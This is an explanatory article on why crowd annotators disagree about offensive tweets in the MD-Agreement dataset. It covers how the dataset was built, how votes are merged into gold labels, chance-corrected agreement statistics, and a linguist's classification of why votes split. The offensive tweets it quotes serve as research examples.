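# Disagreement among crowd annotators about offensive tweets, and what it means for gold labels

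## How crowd workers label a tweet as offensive

An offensive-language classifier is a program that sorts messages into offensive and not offensive. Platforms and researchers want such programs because users post far more than moderators can read. Most classifiers learn from examples. A developer collects thousands of tweets, pays people to label each one, and trains the program to reproduce the labels. The developer keeps some labelled tweets out of training and uses them to test the program afterwards, so human judgement determines both what the program learns and which answers count as correct.

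Crowd workers often disagree about whether a tweet is offensive. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues, 2021) presented MD-Agreement (Multi-Domain Agreement), a dataset in which five people judged each of 10,753 tweets about Covid-19, the 2020 US election and Black Lives Matter. On more than half of the tweets, at least one of the five disagreed with the majority. The dataset is unusual because its makers looked for disagreement, which most dataset makers try to eliminate.

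### Crowd work and the gold label

Much of the labeling has been done through crowdsourcing platforms, online marketplaces for small paid tasks. The best known was Amazon Mechanical Turk, which opened in late 2005. Customers, called "requesters", posted tasks known as Human Intelligence Tasks, or HITs, and workers completed them for a fee. According to Amazon's *Selecting eligible workers*, any active worker could take a HIT unless the requester restricted it to people with certain qualifications. Kauffman (2026), who worked on the site full time, recalls in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* that more than 500,000 workers once signed up, and that the work typically paid badly.

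Mechanical Turk closed for good on September 30, 2026, according to Amazon's *Closure FAQs* (2026), so nobody can repeat earlier studies there. Researchers had been moving away from crowd work well before that. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, audited 2,667 labelling and rating tasks from papers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds programs for handling human language. Crowd workers did 46.7% of the tasks in papers from 2018 to 2021 and 25.0% in papers from 2022 to 2025.

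A crowd worker may misread a tweet, or click at random to earn money faster, so requesters pay several workers to label the same tweet. An *annotator* is a person who labels a tweet, a *vote* is one annotator's label for one tweet, and a tweet's *panel* is the group of annotators who voted on it.

One tweet in the MD-Agreement dataset reads, "This is why so many people think Germans are the worst tourist." Three of its five annotators voted "offensive" and two voted "not offensive". Leonardelli, Uma and colleagues (2023) quote it in *SemEval-2023 Task 11*, their account of a competition for classifiers that learn from disagreement. A dataset maker can record this split vote in three ways.

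| Form of record | The tweet about German tourists |
|---|---|
| Individual labels | not offensive, not offensive, offensive, offensive, offensive, each tied to its annotator |
| Soft label | 0.4 not offensive, 0.6 offensive |
| Majority label | offensive |

*Individual labels* (also called disaggregated labels) are the annotators' votes. The *soft label* is the share of votes that each label received, and the *majority label* is the one that more than half of the panel chose. The individual labels determine the soft label, which determines the majority label, but neither step can be reversed. Another tweet in the dataset, an attack on President Trump over Covid, also drew three "offensive" votes and two "not offensive". It therefore has the same soft label as the tweet about tourists, even if the two panels had no member in common.

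Most developers want a single label per tweet, the *gold label*, which they treat as correct when they train or score a classifier. Turning several votes into that label is called adjudication, and the simplest method is to take the majority label. In *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023) surveyed 591 papers that introduced text datasets. Among those where adjudication applied, 34% took a majority vote, 14% had skilled annotators settle each item by hand, and only 1% used a statistical model that gives more weight to reliable annotators. In 46%, the method was unclear or missing. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found soft labels as an end product in only 14 of their 2,667 tasks.

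Merging votes in this way has been normal in the field for decades, as Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues (2023) note in *Why Don't You Do It Right?*, and it rests on the assumption that a text has one interpretation. Researchers still do it even with data collected to study disagreement. *When Annotators Disagree, Topology Explains* (2025), for example, takes the majority label of MD-Agreement as ground truth and uses the size of the majority as a proxy for how ambiguous a tweet is. Supporters of the opposing view, *perspectivism*, hold that differing judgements belong in the data and that a classifier should model them instead of learning one merged label. The survey *Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing* covers datasets that preserve individual labels and methods for modelling them.

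With five votes and two labels, a panel can split in only three ways, which Leonardelli and her co-authors call *agreement levels*: unanimous (5–0, written A++), mild (4–1, A+) and weak (3–2, A0). The tweet about German tourists is an A0 case. A tweet has *label ambiguity* if competent annotators following the same instructions would label it differently. A weak majority alone doesn't prove this, because one inattentive worker can turn a 4–1 vote into a 3–2 vote.

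Two kinds of number recur in this literature. *Chance-corrected agreement*, as in Fleiss's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha, is agreement beyond what the overall frequency of the labels would produce by itself. If nearly every vote in a dataset is "not offensive", annotators will mostly agree even if they never read the tweets. *F1* is a score for classifiers that runs from 0 to 1. It combines precision (of the tweets that the classifier flags as offensive, the share whose gold label is offensive) with recall (of the tweets whose gold label is offensive, the share that the classifier flags):

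F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

### Building MD-Agreement

*Agreeing to Disagree* is a paper from Fondazione Bruno Kessler, a research institute in Trento, Italy. The researchers first chose search terms for each topic and then collected, in real time, English tweets that contained at least one of them.

| Topic | Main search terms | Collection period, 2020 | Tweets in the final dataset |
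|---|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 | covid-19, coronavirus, ncov, #Wuhan, sarscov2 | January 25 to November 9 | 3,472 |
| US presidential election | #maga, #elections2020, Trump, Biden, Harris, Pence | September 30 to November 4 | 3,490 |
| Black Lives Matter | george floyd, #blm, black lives matter | May 24 to June 16 | 3,791 |

The Covid tweets span more than nine months, while the Black Lives Matter tweets come from about three weeks at the height of the protests over the killing of George Floyd. The main election terms include one campaign's slogan but none from the other, which may have biased that part of the sample.

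The team drew about 400,000 tweets at random from this material, some 130,000 per topic. They suspected that if they had annotators label a random sample of these, most of the money would go on easy tweets, so they trained five classifiers to label the tweets first. All five were versions of BERT, a Google language model that developers adapt to a task by training it further on labelled examples. The training examples came from a 2018 collection of about 100,000 tweets labelled for abuse. The team dropped the spam, merged the "abusive" and "hateful" tweets into one offensive class, and used 15,000 tweets in all.

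The team trained five classifiers in slightly different ways so that their votes could differ. The first used 12,000 tweets for training and 3,000 for validation. The second was trained on the same 12,000 twice. The team repeated only the offensive examples for the third and only the inoffensive ones for the fourth. The fifth used 10,000 tweets for training and 5,000 for validation. Every tweet in the pool received five machine votes, to match the five human votes that the selected tweets would get later.

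The classifiers all agreed on about 92% of the pool, split 4–1 on about 5%, and split 3–2 on the remaining 3%. The team then sampled the three levels of agreement equally. For each topic, it took 1,300 tweets from each level, half of them classified as offensive and half not, for a total of 3,900 tweets per topic and 11,700 overall. A tweet that split the classifiers 3–2 had roughly a one in three chance of being selected, compared with about one in ninety-five for a tweet on which they all agreed.

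Five native speakers from the United States voted on each selected tweet through Mechanical Turk. Each task, or HIT, had five tweets, and the team put a check tweet into every HIT. Three expert linguists had labeled a pool of tweets, and the team used those on which all three agreed as check tweets. If a worker got the check tweet wrong, the team discarded the HIT. When the work was over, the team also deleted every vote by any worker who had scored below 70% on the check tweets, then dropped the tweets that had fewer than five votes left.

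This left 10,753 tweets and 53,765 votes. The total is 947 tweets short of the plan, with 428 missing for Covid, 410 for the election and only 109 for Black Lives Matter. However, the final dataset has 2,097 tweets that all five classifiers had labeled offensive, more than the planned 1,950, so the team apparently added some along the way. These differences don't matter much for the dataset as a whole, but the balance between levels is approximate.

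Workers earned about $6 an hour on average, less than the US federal minimum wage of $7.25, and tended to stay for about 20 minutes at a time. The team paid for completed HITs even when it later discarded the votes for low accuracy. It also exchanged emails with workers who had been blocked over their answers to the check tweets, and let several back in.

These checks are good at catching workers who click at random. Sandri and colleagues, who later had a linguist review many of the disputed tweets, attribute the scarcity of plain errors to them. But the check tweets are easy ones, on which three linguists agreed, so passing shows only that a worker was paying attention and shares the linguists' sense of the clear cases. It doesn't show how well the worker judges tweets that divide careful readers. The checks may also have removed a few people who read carefully and sincerely disagreed with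 the linguists, but the published data don't show how many.

### The instructions

Each worker saw a short introduction naming the topic, followed by the question "Would you find the content of the messages offensive?" The next sentence was an instruction to judge the tweets only by their abusive content, independently of "your opinion". For election tweets, that phrase was replaced with "your political orientation".

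The team then defined offensive language as profanity, or strongly impolite, rude, violent or vulgar language, in which the writer used angry or hurtful words to insult or debase a particular person or group. It could be derogatory about race, religion, disability and the like. Sarcasm and jokes counted if the writer meant them to hurt. Everything else was "normal". The team ended by warning workers that the HIT might contain a check tweet, and that a wrong answer to it would mean automatic rejection.

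These instructions conflict. Workers must report their own reaction but discount part of it, and they must apply a definition that depends on what the writer of the tweet intended. In the case of the German tourists, a worker in Ohio may feel no offence and still recognise a sneer at a nationality, so either vote is a fair reading of the task. The threat of rejection also gives workers who want to keep the fee a reason to guess what the researchers would answer.

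Annotators also disagree about swearing. Read literally, the definition covers vulgar language only when it has a target. Yet in *Agreeing to Disagree*, three out of five annotators called the tweet "I love this shit! #BlackLivesMatter" offensive. (The paper's examples are slightly reworded to protect the people who wrote them.) When the same team later relabelled tweets from a dataset whose makers count all profanity as offensive, they had to add that rule to their instructions.

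Leonardelli and colleagues deliberately asked annotators to set their opinions aside, citing earlier research in which annotators showed less bias after being told where it might arise. This request affects how the votes should be interpreted. Disagreement is mostly a fault to fix when annotators are asked to apply a rule, but it is the finding when they are asked for their own reactions. MD-Agreement combines the two approaches. If the request worked, the votes understate how much people of different politics differ over these tweets in ordinary life.

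### Sought-out disagreement and unknown annotators

The team chose difficult tweets on purpose, so the share of split votes in MD-Agreement doesn't estimate how often people disagree about tweets in general. To correct for this, the team measured how often human panels split for each kind of classifier verdict in the annotated sample, then applied those rates to the verdicts on all 400,000 tweets. By this projection, about 12% of the pool would split a panel 3–2, compared with 28% of the dataset. Offensive tweets are also over-represented, at 31% of the dataset by majority label and about 11% of the pool. The projection depends on the annotated tweets being typical of tweets with the same kind of verdict. The pool itself is also very different from Twitter at large, since every tweet in it contains a search term for one of three heated subjects.

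The classifiers could pick out tweets that nobody would mind, but their agreement that a tweet was offensive did little to predict whether people would agree with each other. In the paper's cross-tabulation of classifier and human votes, only 8% of human panels split 3–2 when all five classifiers had voted "not offensive", compared with 33% when all five had voted "offensive" and 34% when the classifiers had themselves split 3–2.

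Little is known about the annotators. In 2021 the team withheld even the workers' identification numbers to prevent anyone from profiling individuals. A later release, for the 2023 competition, included anonymous identifiers for more than 800 annotators, who cast an average of at most 67 votes each. Researchers can use these identifiers to follow one annotator across tweets and see, for instance, that the person rarely votes "offensive", but they cannot learn the person's age, gender, race or party. Another dataset in the same competition, of Arabic tweets that three people labelled for sexism, does include each annotator's gender and political outlook.

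MD-Agreement does not report its annotators' political orientation, which is typical. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that authors had reported it in 15 of the 2,667 tasks. The omission matters more here than in most datasets because two of the three topics are openly political and the team had asked for politically neutral votes. Without this information, nobody can check whether the Trump and Biden supporters among the 800 annotators voted neutrally.

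## What agreement statistics measure

Even without knowing who the annotators are, a researcher can measure how often they agree. Several statistics do this, and they don't always rank datasets in the same order, so it helps to work through one set of votes by hand. Leonardelli and colleagues published the number of MD-Agreement tweets at each count of "offensive" votes:

| "Offensive" votes out of five | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
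|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 3,669 | 2,043 | 1,673 | 1,389 | 1,113 | 866 |

The agreement figures that follow for MD-Agreement are calculations from these published counts.

### Counting matching pairs

Five annotators form ten pairs. *Raw pairwise agreement* is the share of pairs whose two votes match, averaged over all tweets. In a unanimous panel all ten pairs match. In a 4–1 panel six do, because the dissenter belongs to four pairs and none of them match. In a 3–2 panel only four match, three on the majority side and one on the minority side. For a tweet with n votes, of which n_j went to label j, the formula is:

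P_i = Σ n_j(n_j − 1) / (n(n − 1))

MD-Agreement has 4,535 unanimous tweets, 3,156 with a 4–1 vote and 3,062 with a 3–2 vote, so:

P = (4,535 × 1 + 3,156 × 0.6 + 3,062 × 0.4) / 10,753 = 0.712

Two annotators picked at random from the same panel therefore agreed 71% of the time. This is less impressive than it sounds, because with five votes and two labels, a panel's agreement can't fall below 40%, and annotators who tossed coins would average 50%. In *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to choosing agreement measures, James (2026) recommends raw agreement as a baseline but warns that it overstates reliability, especially when one label is much more common than the other.

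### Subtracting chance

Fleiss's kappa, which the statistician Joseph Fleiss introduced in 1971, corrects raw agreement for chance:

κ = (P − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Pe is chance agreement: the probability that two votes match when someone draws both at random from the whole dataset, ignoring which tweets they belong to. In MD-Agreement 18,338 of the 53,765 votes, or 34.1%, are "offensive". Two random votes are both "offensive" with probability 0.341² and both "not offensive" with probability 0.659², so Pe is 0.551. Then:

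κ = (0.712 − 0.551) / (1 − 0.551) = 0.36

The annotators agreed at a level a little over a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. A kappa of 0 means panels agree no more than random draws would, and a negative kappa means they agree less.

"Chance" here is a benchmark, and using it doesn't imply that annotators label at random. Coefficients calculate this benchmark differently. Cohen's kappa, an older measure for two annotators, uses each annotator's own label frequencies, so the chance level depends on whether the two have similar labeling habits. Fleiss's kappa pools everybody's votes, which suits crowd work, where different tweets may be labeled by entirely different people.

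Krippendorff's alpha, which comes from the study of media content, starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − Do / De

Do is the observed disagreement, the share of pairs that don't match (0.288 in MD-Agreement). De is the disagreement expected if all the votes were shuffled among the tweets. It differs from Fleiss's benchmark only in that it never pairs a vote with itself. When every tweet has the same number of votes, alpha equals κ + (1 − κ)/N, where N is the total number of votes. MD-Agreement has 53,765 votes, so its alpha is only about 0.00001 higher than its kappa, and both round to 0.36. In a pilot study with twenty votes and the same kappa, alpha would be about 0.39.

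In practice, Fleiss's kappa and alpha differ in how they handle missing votes. Fleiss's kappa requires the same number of votes on every tweet, as MD-Agreement has. Alpha allows the number to vary, using whatever pairs of votes exist and ignoring only tweets with a single vote. But it can't correct for votes that are missing for a reason. OLID (Offensive Language Identification Dataset), a collection of 14,100 English tweets, has two votes per tweet and a third only where the first two differed, according to the competition report *SemEval-2019 Task 6* (2019). Suppose two annotators choosing between two labels disagreed on 40% of tweets, and each of those tweets then got a third vote. Alpha's observed disagreement would be 33%, because the third vote always matches one of the first two.

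### Similar splits, different kappas

Leonardelli and colleagues also published counts for two other groups of tweets. For the first, the unselected pool of 400,000, the counts are projections. The second is a random sample of 1,173 tweets from the English test set of OffensEval 2020, a competition for offensive-language classifiers. The team collected five new votes on each of these tweets through Mechanical Turk. The lower half of this table is again calculated from the published counts.

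| | MD-Agreement | Projection onto the pool | OffensEval sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 "offensive" votes | 34.1% | 65.1% | 64.4% |
| 1 | 19.0% | 15.5% | 5.8% |
| 2 | 15.6% | 7.9% | 4.6% |
| 3 | 12.9% | 4.5% | 5.0% |
| 4 | 10.4% | 3.6% | 9.0% |
| 5 | 8.1% | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| Share of all votes that are "offensive" | 34.1% | 15.2% | 24.4% |
| Raw agreement | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Chance agreement | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
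| Fleiss's kappa | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.68 |

The projection and the OffensEval sample have kappas of 0.42 and 0.68, but they are similar by several other measures. Nearly the same share of tweets drew no "offensive" votes. Panels split 3–2 on 12% of the tweets in the projection and 10% in the sample, and raw agreement differs by three points. Leonardelli and colleagues concluded that the two distributions of agreement are in line with each other, and suggested that a small share of disputed tweets may be natural for Twitter.

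The reason is in the middle rows. Among OffensEval tweets with at least one "offensive" vote, 57% had four or five such votes. In the projection only 20% did, and tweets with one "offensive" vote outnumber those with five by more than four to one. If we pick an "offensive" vote at random and then pick another member of the same panel, the second person also voted "offensive" 76% of the time in the OffensEval sample but only 50% of the time in the projection. With two labels, kappa is this figure corrected for the overall share of "offensive" votes. For the projection that gives (0.505 − 0.152) / (1 − 0.152) = 0.416, the same as before.

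So the high raw agreement in the projection comes mostly from tweets that nobody finds offensive. When one annotator finds a tweet offensive, the chance that another will too is close to 50%.

The OffensEval sample was labelled under different conditions, so its higher agreement doesn't show that people agree better about that kind of tweet. The added rule that all profanity is offensive applied only to this sample. Swear words are easy to spot, so the rule should push votes towards four and five. The use of classifiers to select tweets for the test set probably made agreement easier too. In *SemEval-2020 Task 12*, the organisers' report on the competition, Zampieri, Nakov and colleagues (2020) explain that classifiers picked the candidate offensive tweets, which people then labelled. The organisers then added 2,500 tweets that the classifiers had marked as inoffensive, without any human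 check. Those 2,500 make up 64% of the test set, almost exactly the share of the re-annotated sample that drew no "offensive" vote, though that may be a coincidence. The counts alone can't separate the effect of the instructions from the effect of the selection.

### When one label dominates

The projected votes have a raw agreement of 0.85, which sounds good, but a kappa of 0.42, which sounds poor. When 85% of votes carry the same label, random pairs already match 74% of the time. That leaves only 0.26 between chance and perfect agreement, so each mismatch lowers kappa more. If chance agreement were as low as in the OffensEval sample, the same raw agreement would give a kappa of 0.59. Statisticians call this the prevalence problem or the kappa paradox.

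Hate-speech datasets can have similar rates of unanimous agreement but very different values of Cohen's kappa. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) list both statistics for 40 datasets. Annotators agreed unanimously on 75% of English posts from the social network Gab, with a kappa of 0.28, and on 81% of posts in Igbo, a Nigerian language, with a kappa of 0.73. Only about 9% of the Gab posts count as hate speech, whereas the Igbo posts are spread over three labels, the largest of which covers 68%.

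Cohen's kappa stops being informative when one of two annotators chooses the dominant label every time. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms that people describe on social media, reports a kappa of exactly 0.000 on subsets where this happened. For example, if one annotator answers "correct" for all of 100 items and the other for 97 of them, they agree on 97%. Chance agreement is also 97%, so kappa is zero.

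One remedy is Gwet's AC1, which defines chance agreement differently. For two labels, its chance agreement is 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of either label. This shrinks towards zero as one label becomes dominant, while kappa's chance agreement rises towards one. AC1 is 0.48 for MD-Agreement, 0.80 for the projection and 0.81 for the OffensEval sample. The last two are practically tied by this measure, so whether they appear to differ depends on the choice of coefficient.

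There is a reasonable argument for AC1. If most tweets really are harmless, annotators who agree that they are harmless have judged them correctly, and it seems unfair to subtract that agreement as chance. But AC1 also gives high scores to annotators who aren't reading. If everyone voted "offensive" at random 15.2% of the time, kappa would be 0, as it should be, while AC1 would be 0.65. This is a serious defect for offensive language, where the rare label is the one that matters.

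Recent papers mostly respond by reporting more than one number. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which compares labels that two AI models gave to research papers, reports raw agreement, Cohen's kappa and AC1, with confidence intervals. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) adds raw agreement to alpha and kappa, so that readers can tell inconsistent judging from an artefact of lopsided labels. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), annotators labelled some tweets as scams, a rare category with a low kappa despite raw agreement above 97%. The study therefore repeated its comparison of how often scams and hate speech were removed, using definitions of a scam that ranged from a tweet flagged by at least one annotator to a tweet flagged by all three. This test shows whether the disagreement affects the conclusion, which no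 coefficient can show. For a dataset with five votes per item and two labels, the best supplement is a count of the items with each of the six possible vote splits, which fits on a single line.

### Thresholds

Many papers describe agreement coefficients in words, usually on a scale that J. Richard Landis and Gary Koch published in 1977. They called values from 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect", but offered no evidence for these cut-offs. Klaus Krippendorff set a stricter standard for alpha. He advised relying on data at 0.8 or above, drawing only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.8, and discarding the rest. He reasoned that the minimum should be higher when a mistaken conclusion would be more serious, so even these numbers are defaults for people who don't know how serious a mistake would be.

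On the first scale, MD-Agreement is "fair", the projection "moderate" and the OffensEval sample "substantial". On the second, a researcher would discard MD-Agreement and the projection and treat the OffensEval votes with caution. But MD-Agreement and the projection have the same instructions and pool of workers. They differ only in the mix of tweets, because the team selected hard ones for the dataset. Researchers who apply a threshold are using kappa to grade the annotation, but much of the grade here reflects which tweets were chosen.

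Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects. They found no consensus on which agreement coefficient to use or what value counts as good. The interviewees still aimed for high agreement, even when they doubted it was the best sign of quality, partly because outsiders expected to see it.

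High agreement also doesn't make labels correct. A labeller can be highly consistent and still give answers that depend on the task design. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026), seven language models labelled tweets for offensive language and hate speech under varying task designs. The median kappa across repeated runs of the same model with the same design was 0.91, "almost perfect" on the usual scale. It fell to 0.76 when the design changed, and was 0.54 against the human majority label.

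### Figures from earlier tweet datasets

Researchers reported annotator agreement on offensive and hateful tweets well before MD-Agreement. Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, studied German tweets about the refugee crisis. Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, collected English tweets containing terms from a hate-speech lexicon. Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting the Type and Target of Offensive Posts in Social Media*, introduced OLID, and the OffensEval 2020 organisers added test data in five languages.

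| Dataset | Labels | Votes behind the figure | Reported agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| German refugee tweets | hate speech or not | pairs drawn from six researchers | α = 0.38 |
| Twenty of the German tweets | hate speech, ban, degree of offence | 56 survey participants | α = 0.18 to 0.29 |
| Davidson and colleagues | hate speech, offensive, neither | three or more crowd workers per tweet | platform score of 92% |
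| OLID | offensive or not | five annotators, 21 trial tweets | κ = 0.83 |
| OffensEval 2020, Turkish | offensive or not | two volunteers per tweet, 5,000 tweets | κ = 0.76 |
| OffensEval 2020, English | offensive or not | a small set that classifiers had marked offensive | 0.988 |

The studies asked different questions about different tweets. The annotators were researchers in one case and volunteers or crowd workers in others, so the last column doesn't show that annotators got better. Several of the numbers also measure something other than what they seem to.

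The 92% that Davidson and colleagues report is a score from the crowdsourcing platform CrowdFlower, not raw pairwise agreement. By the paper's percentages, annotators were unanimous on about 66% of tweets and split two to one on about 31%. *HateCheck* (2020), a set of tests for hate-speech classifiers, reports that 92.0% of the tweets had exactly three annotators. That figure matches the platform's score by coincidence. If every tweet is treated as having three annotators, raw pairwise agreement is about 77%. The platform's score also doesn't show how agreement varied by label. Annotators were unanimous on about 70% of the tweets with an "offensive" majority, compared with roughly a quarter of those with a "hate speech" majority.

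OLID's kappa of 0.83 comes from a trial round of 21 tweets, before the crowd workers started. With so few tweets, a 3–2 split instead of a unanimous vote on just one would change kappa by about 0.06. During the main annotation, the first two crowd workers to label a tweet agreed about 60% of the time, but Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues counted agreement only when both chose the same answer on whether the tweet was offensive, whether it had a target and what kind of target that was. The paper doesn't report agreement on offensiveness alone, which must have been at least as high. The rule that all profanity is offensive probably raised agreement here as well.

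The OffensEval organisers report an agreement of 0.988 as Fleiss's kappa, but *SOLID* (Rosenthal, Atanasova and colleagues, 2020), the paper on the dataset behind the English test, gives the same number as raw agreement among five co-authors on 48 tweets. The two measures can differ widely when classifiers have already marked all the tweets as offensive. If 47 of the 48 tweets drew five "offensive" votes and the last drew three, raw agreement would be 0.9875, but kappa would be only 0.24 because nearly every vote would be the same.

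### What a single coefficient hides

A coefficient shows neither how frequent each label is nor which tweets are in dispute. A 4–1 vote adds 0.4 to the total disagreement and a 3–2 vote adds 0.6, so three mildly disputed tweets add as much as two badly disputed ones. A dataset with a few badly disputed tweets can therefore have the same kappa as one with dissent scattered across many tweets. For this reason, James advises researchers to report a measure of how votes spread over the labels alongside any coefficient, and to look for patterns in the disagreement.

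The simplest measure for one tweet is its vote share, the "offensive" part of the soft label. Another is entropy, which is 0 when everyone agrees and rises as the votes even out:

H = −Σ p_j log₂ p_j

Here p_j is the share of votes for label j, and labels without votes add nothing. With two labels the maximum is 1, which five votes can't reach because they can't divide equally. A unanimous panel has an entropy of 0, a 4–1 panel 0.72 and a 3–2 panel 0.97. The average is 0.49 in MD-Agreement, 0.26 in the projection and 0.20 in the OffensEval sample. Entropy is useful for finding disputed tweets, but unlike vote share, it discards the direction of the vote, so a tweet with two "offensive" votes scores the same as one with three.

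Both measures are unreliable with only five votes. If one in five annotators would call a tweet offensive, the chance that a panel of five includes none of them is 0.8⁵, or 33%. The tweet would then appear as a unanimous "not offensive" with an entropy of 0. The 3,669 tweets on which nobody voted "offensive" must include some that a sixth annotator would have called offensive.

Averaging more votes gives a more repeatable result, even when individual annotators agree poorly. Ross and colleagues showed Twitter's definition of hateful conduct to 25 of their 56 participants and left the other 31 to use their own judgement. Alpha was never above 0.29 in either group, on any question. Yet the percentages of each group that called a tweet hate speech had a correlation of 0.895 across the twenty tweets. The Spearman–Brown formula shows why these results are compatible. If single votes have reliability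 r, the average of n votes has reliability nr / (1 + (n − 1)r). For groups of 25 and 31 and alphas between 0.18 and 0.29, the formula predicts a correlation between about 0.86 and 0.92.

The same formula gives a rough estimate of how reliable five votes are in MD-Agreement. With a kappa of 0.36, vote shares from two separate panels of five should correlate at about 0.74, provided that both panels come from the same kind of crowd. Vote shares can therefore be moderately stable even when kappa is too low to meet Krippendorff's rule. Correlation is a more lenient measure, however, because a constant gap between groups does not lower it. For example, participants without the definition called 40% of tweets hate speech on average, compared with 33% among those who had it, though this gap is small enough to be due to chance.

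Fleiss's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha also treat annotators as interchangeable, so they don't show who dissents. The lone "offensive" votes on 2,043 MD-Agreement tweets could come from a small group of strict annotators who objected repeatedly, or from hundreds of people who each objected once or twice. Kappa would be 0.36 either way. Researchers need the annotator identifiers to tell these cases apart.

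Identifiers still don't show whether a dissenter chose the label deliberately. To investigate, a researcher can give the same person the same tweet again some weeks later, which measures test–retest reliability. Labels from careless clicks should change more often than labels that reflect firm opinions. Harvey and colleagues cite a search of more than 80,000 papers in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of language-processing research, which found only 56 that reported such a check.

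## Error, ambiguity, missing context and differing judgement

A 3–2 vote can have at least four causes. An annotator may have clicked carelessly. The wording may be ambiguous, so that annotators interpreted the tweet differently. The tweet may depend on a thread or news story that they couldn't see. Or they may all have understood it the same way but disagreed about whether it was offensive. Each cause suggests a different remedy, as these tweets with split votes from MD-Agreement illustrate.

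| Possible cause | Tweet | What should reduce the disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Careless vote | "In a singular voice, art across the world.." | Asking the same annotator again |
| More than one reading | "Who knew a side effect of COVID would be gross incompetence." | Telling annotators which reading the writer meant |
| Absent context | "Should a thrown this clowns bike off the bridge!" | Showing the thread |
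| Differing judgement | "2nd wave about to be a bitch" | None of these |

Anyone who called the first tweet offensive almost certainly made a mistake, but the others are harder to classify. The joke about incompetence is plainly sarcastic, yet it names no target. One annotator may read it as an insult to a particular politician and another as a complaint about government in general, so the disagreement could be put down to ambiguity or to missing context. The rhetorical question "What is it with these kids of leftist politicians?", which also split a panel 3–2, could likewise be a sneer at a whole group or a reaction to news about one family.

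An "offensive" vote on the tweet about the second wave of Covid can have several causes, and the vote alone doesn't show which one applies. The tweet's meaning is clear, but under the instructions profanity needs a human target, and a virus isn't one. The annotator may have forgotten this definition, which is an error. They may have thought that profanity was enough by itself, which is a problem with the instructions. Or they may feel that the swear word demeans women whatever it refers to, which is a judgement.

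### A linguist's classification of split tweets

Sandri and colleagues investigated why annotators disagreed. A trained linguist read 2,574 MD-Agreement tweets with split votes and assigned each a main cause, using four categories and thirteen subtypes that the team refined during the work.

| Category | Subtypes | 3–2 votes | 4–1 votes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subjectivity | personal bias, swearing, threatening language | 996 | 703 | 1,699 (66%) |
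| Ambiguity | analogy, false assertion, rhetorical question, sarcasm, word play, reported speech | 302 | 201 | 503 (20%) |
| Missing information | no context, incomplete message, ungrammatical or non-standard language | 218 | 142 | 360 (14%) |
| Sloppy annotation | noise | 2 | 10 | 12 (0.5%) |

"Ambiguity" here covers only a tweet's wording, so it is narrower than label ambiguity. It includes analogies, such as the metaphor calling Trump "a walking petri dish", and false assertions that the writer can't mean literally, such as the claim that George Floyd cured Covid-19. It also includes reported speech, such as headlines, which an annotator may mistake for the writer's own opinion. "Missing information" includes tweets with no context, where links or pronouns refer to something outside the tweet, and non-standard language, such as slang or dialect that an annotator may not know.

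About 40% of the tweets had more than one cause of disagreement, and the table counts only the first. Tweets counted under subjectivity were the most likely to have a second cause, usually missing information. Subjectivity therefore seemed to be the main cause in those 1,699 tweets, but in many of them it wasn't the only one.

A second linguist labelled 200 of the tweets, half with a 3–2 split among annotators and half with a 4–1 split. Cohen's kappa between the two linguists was 0.59, so they often disagreed about why the annotators had disagreed. They then discussed their differences and settled on a label.

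### Inferring causes from the text

Without access to the annotators' reasons, the linguist could recognize carelessness only when the right answer was obvious. A careless vote on a borderline tweet looks the same as a considered one, so the 12 cases counted as sloppy annotation are a minimum.

The pattern of votes is better evidence that careless slips aren't the main cause of disagreement. Suppose every tweet had one clear answer and each annotator independently got it wrong 3% of the time. About 13% of panels would split 4–1 and fewer than 1% would split 3–2. But MD-Agreement has almost as many 3–2 votes as 4–1 votes. To produce that ratio, annotators would have to slip 27% of the time, and then only 21% of panels would be unanimous, compared with 42% in the dataset. Many of the tweets must therefore be ones that attentive people are likely to disagree about.

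The largest subtype, personal bias, has a more serious problem. Under the guidelines, the linguist had to look for words that people interpret subjectively, such as "racist", "clown" and "liar", or for opinions on matters such as masks and vaccines. The tweet about the clown's bike would meet that test, though Leonardelli and colleagues had used it as an example of missing context. Sandri and colleagues justify the approach by arguing that bias is very likely when a tweet concerns a divisive topic, as every tweet in MD-Agreement does. The counts can't show that such topics cause bias, because the linguist assumed the connection when counting.

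Sandri and colleagues also suggest that the annotators who found attacks on Trump inoffensive "were likely to be Biden supporters", but the dataset doesn't record anyone's politics. In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of methods for modelling disagreement, Xu and Jurgens (2026) object that this scheme treats the annotator's identity as something to infer from the text. Evidence about bias has to come from studies that ask annotators about their views.

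The linguist labelled only split tweets, so there was no comparison group. Unanimous tweets also contain swearing and insults. For example, all five annotators called "Crazy idiots. This is batshit bullshit." offensive. If swearing is as common in unanimous tweets as in split ones, it doesn't explain the splits. The four categories also make up nearly the same shares of 3–2 and 4–1 votes, so knowing the supposed cause of a split does little to help predict which of the two votes it produced.

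### Classifier results by cause

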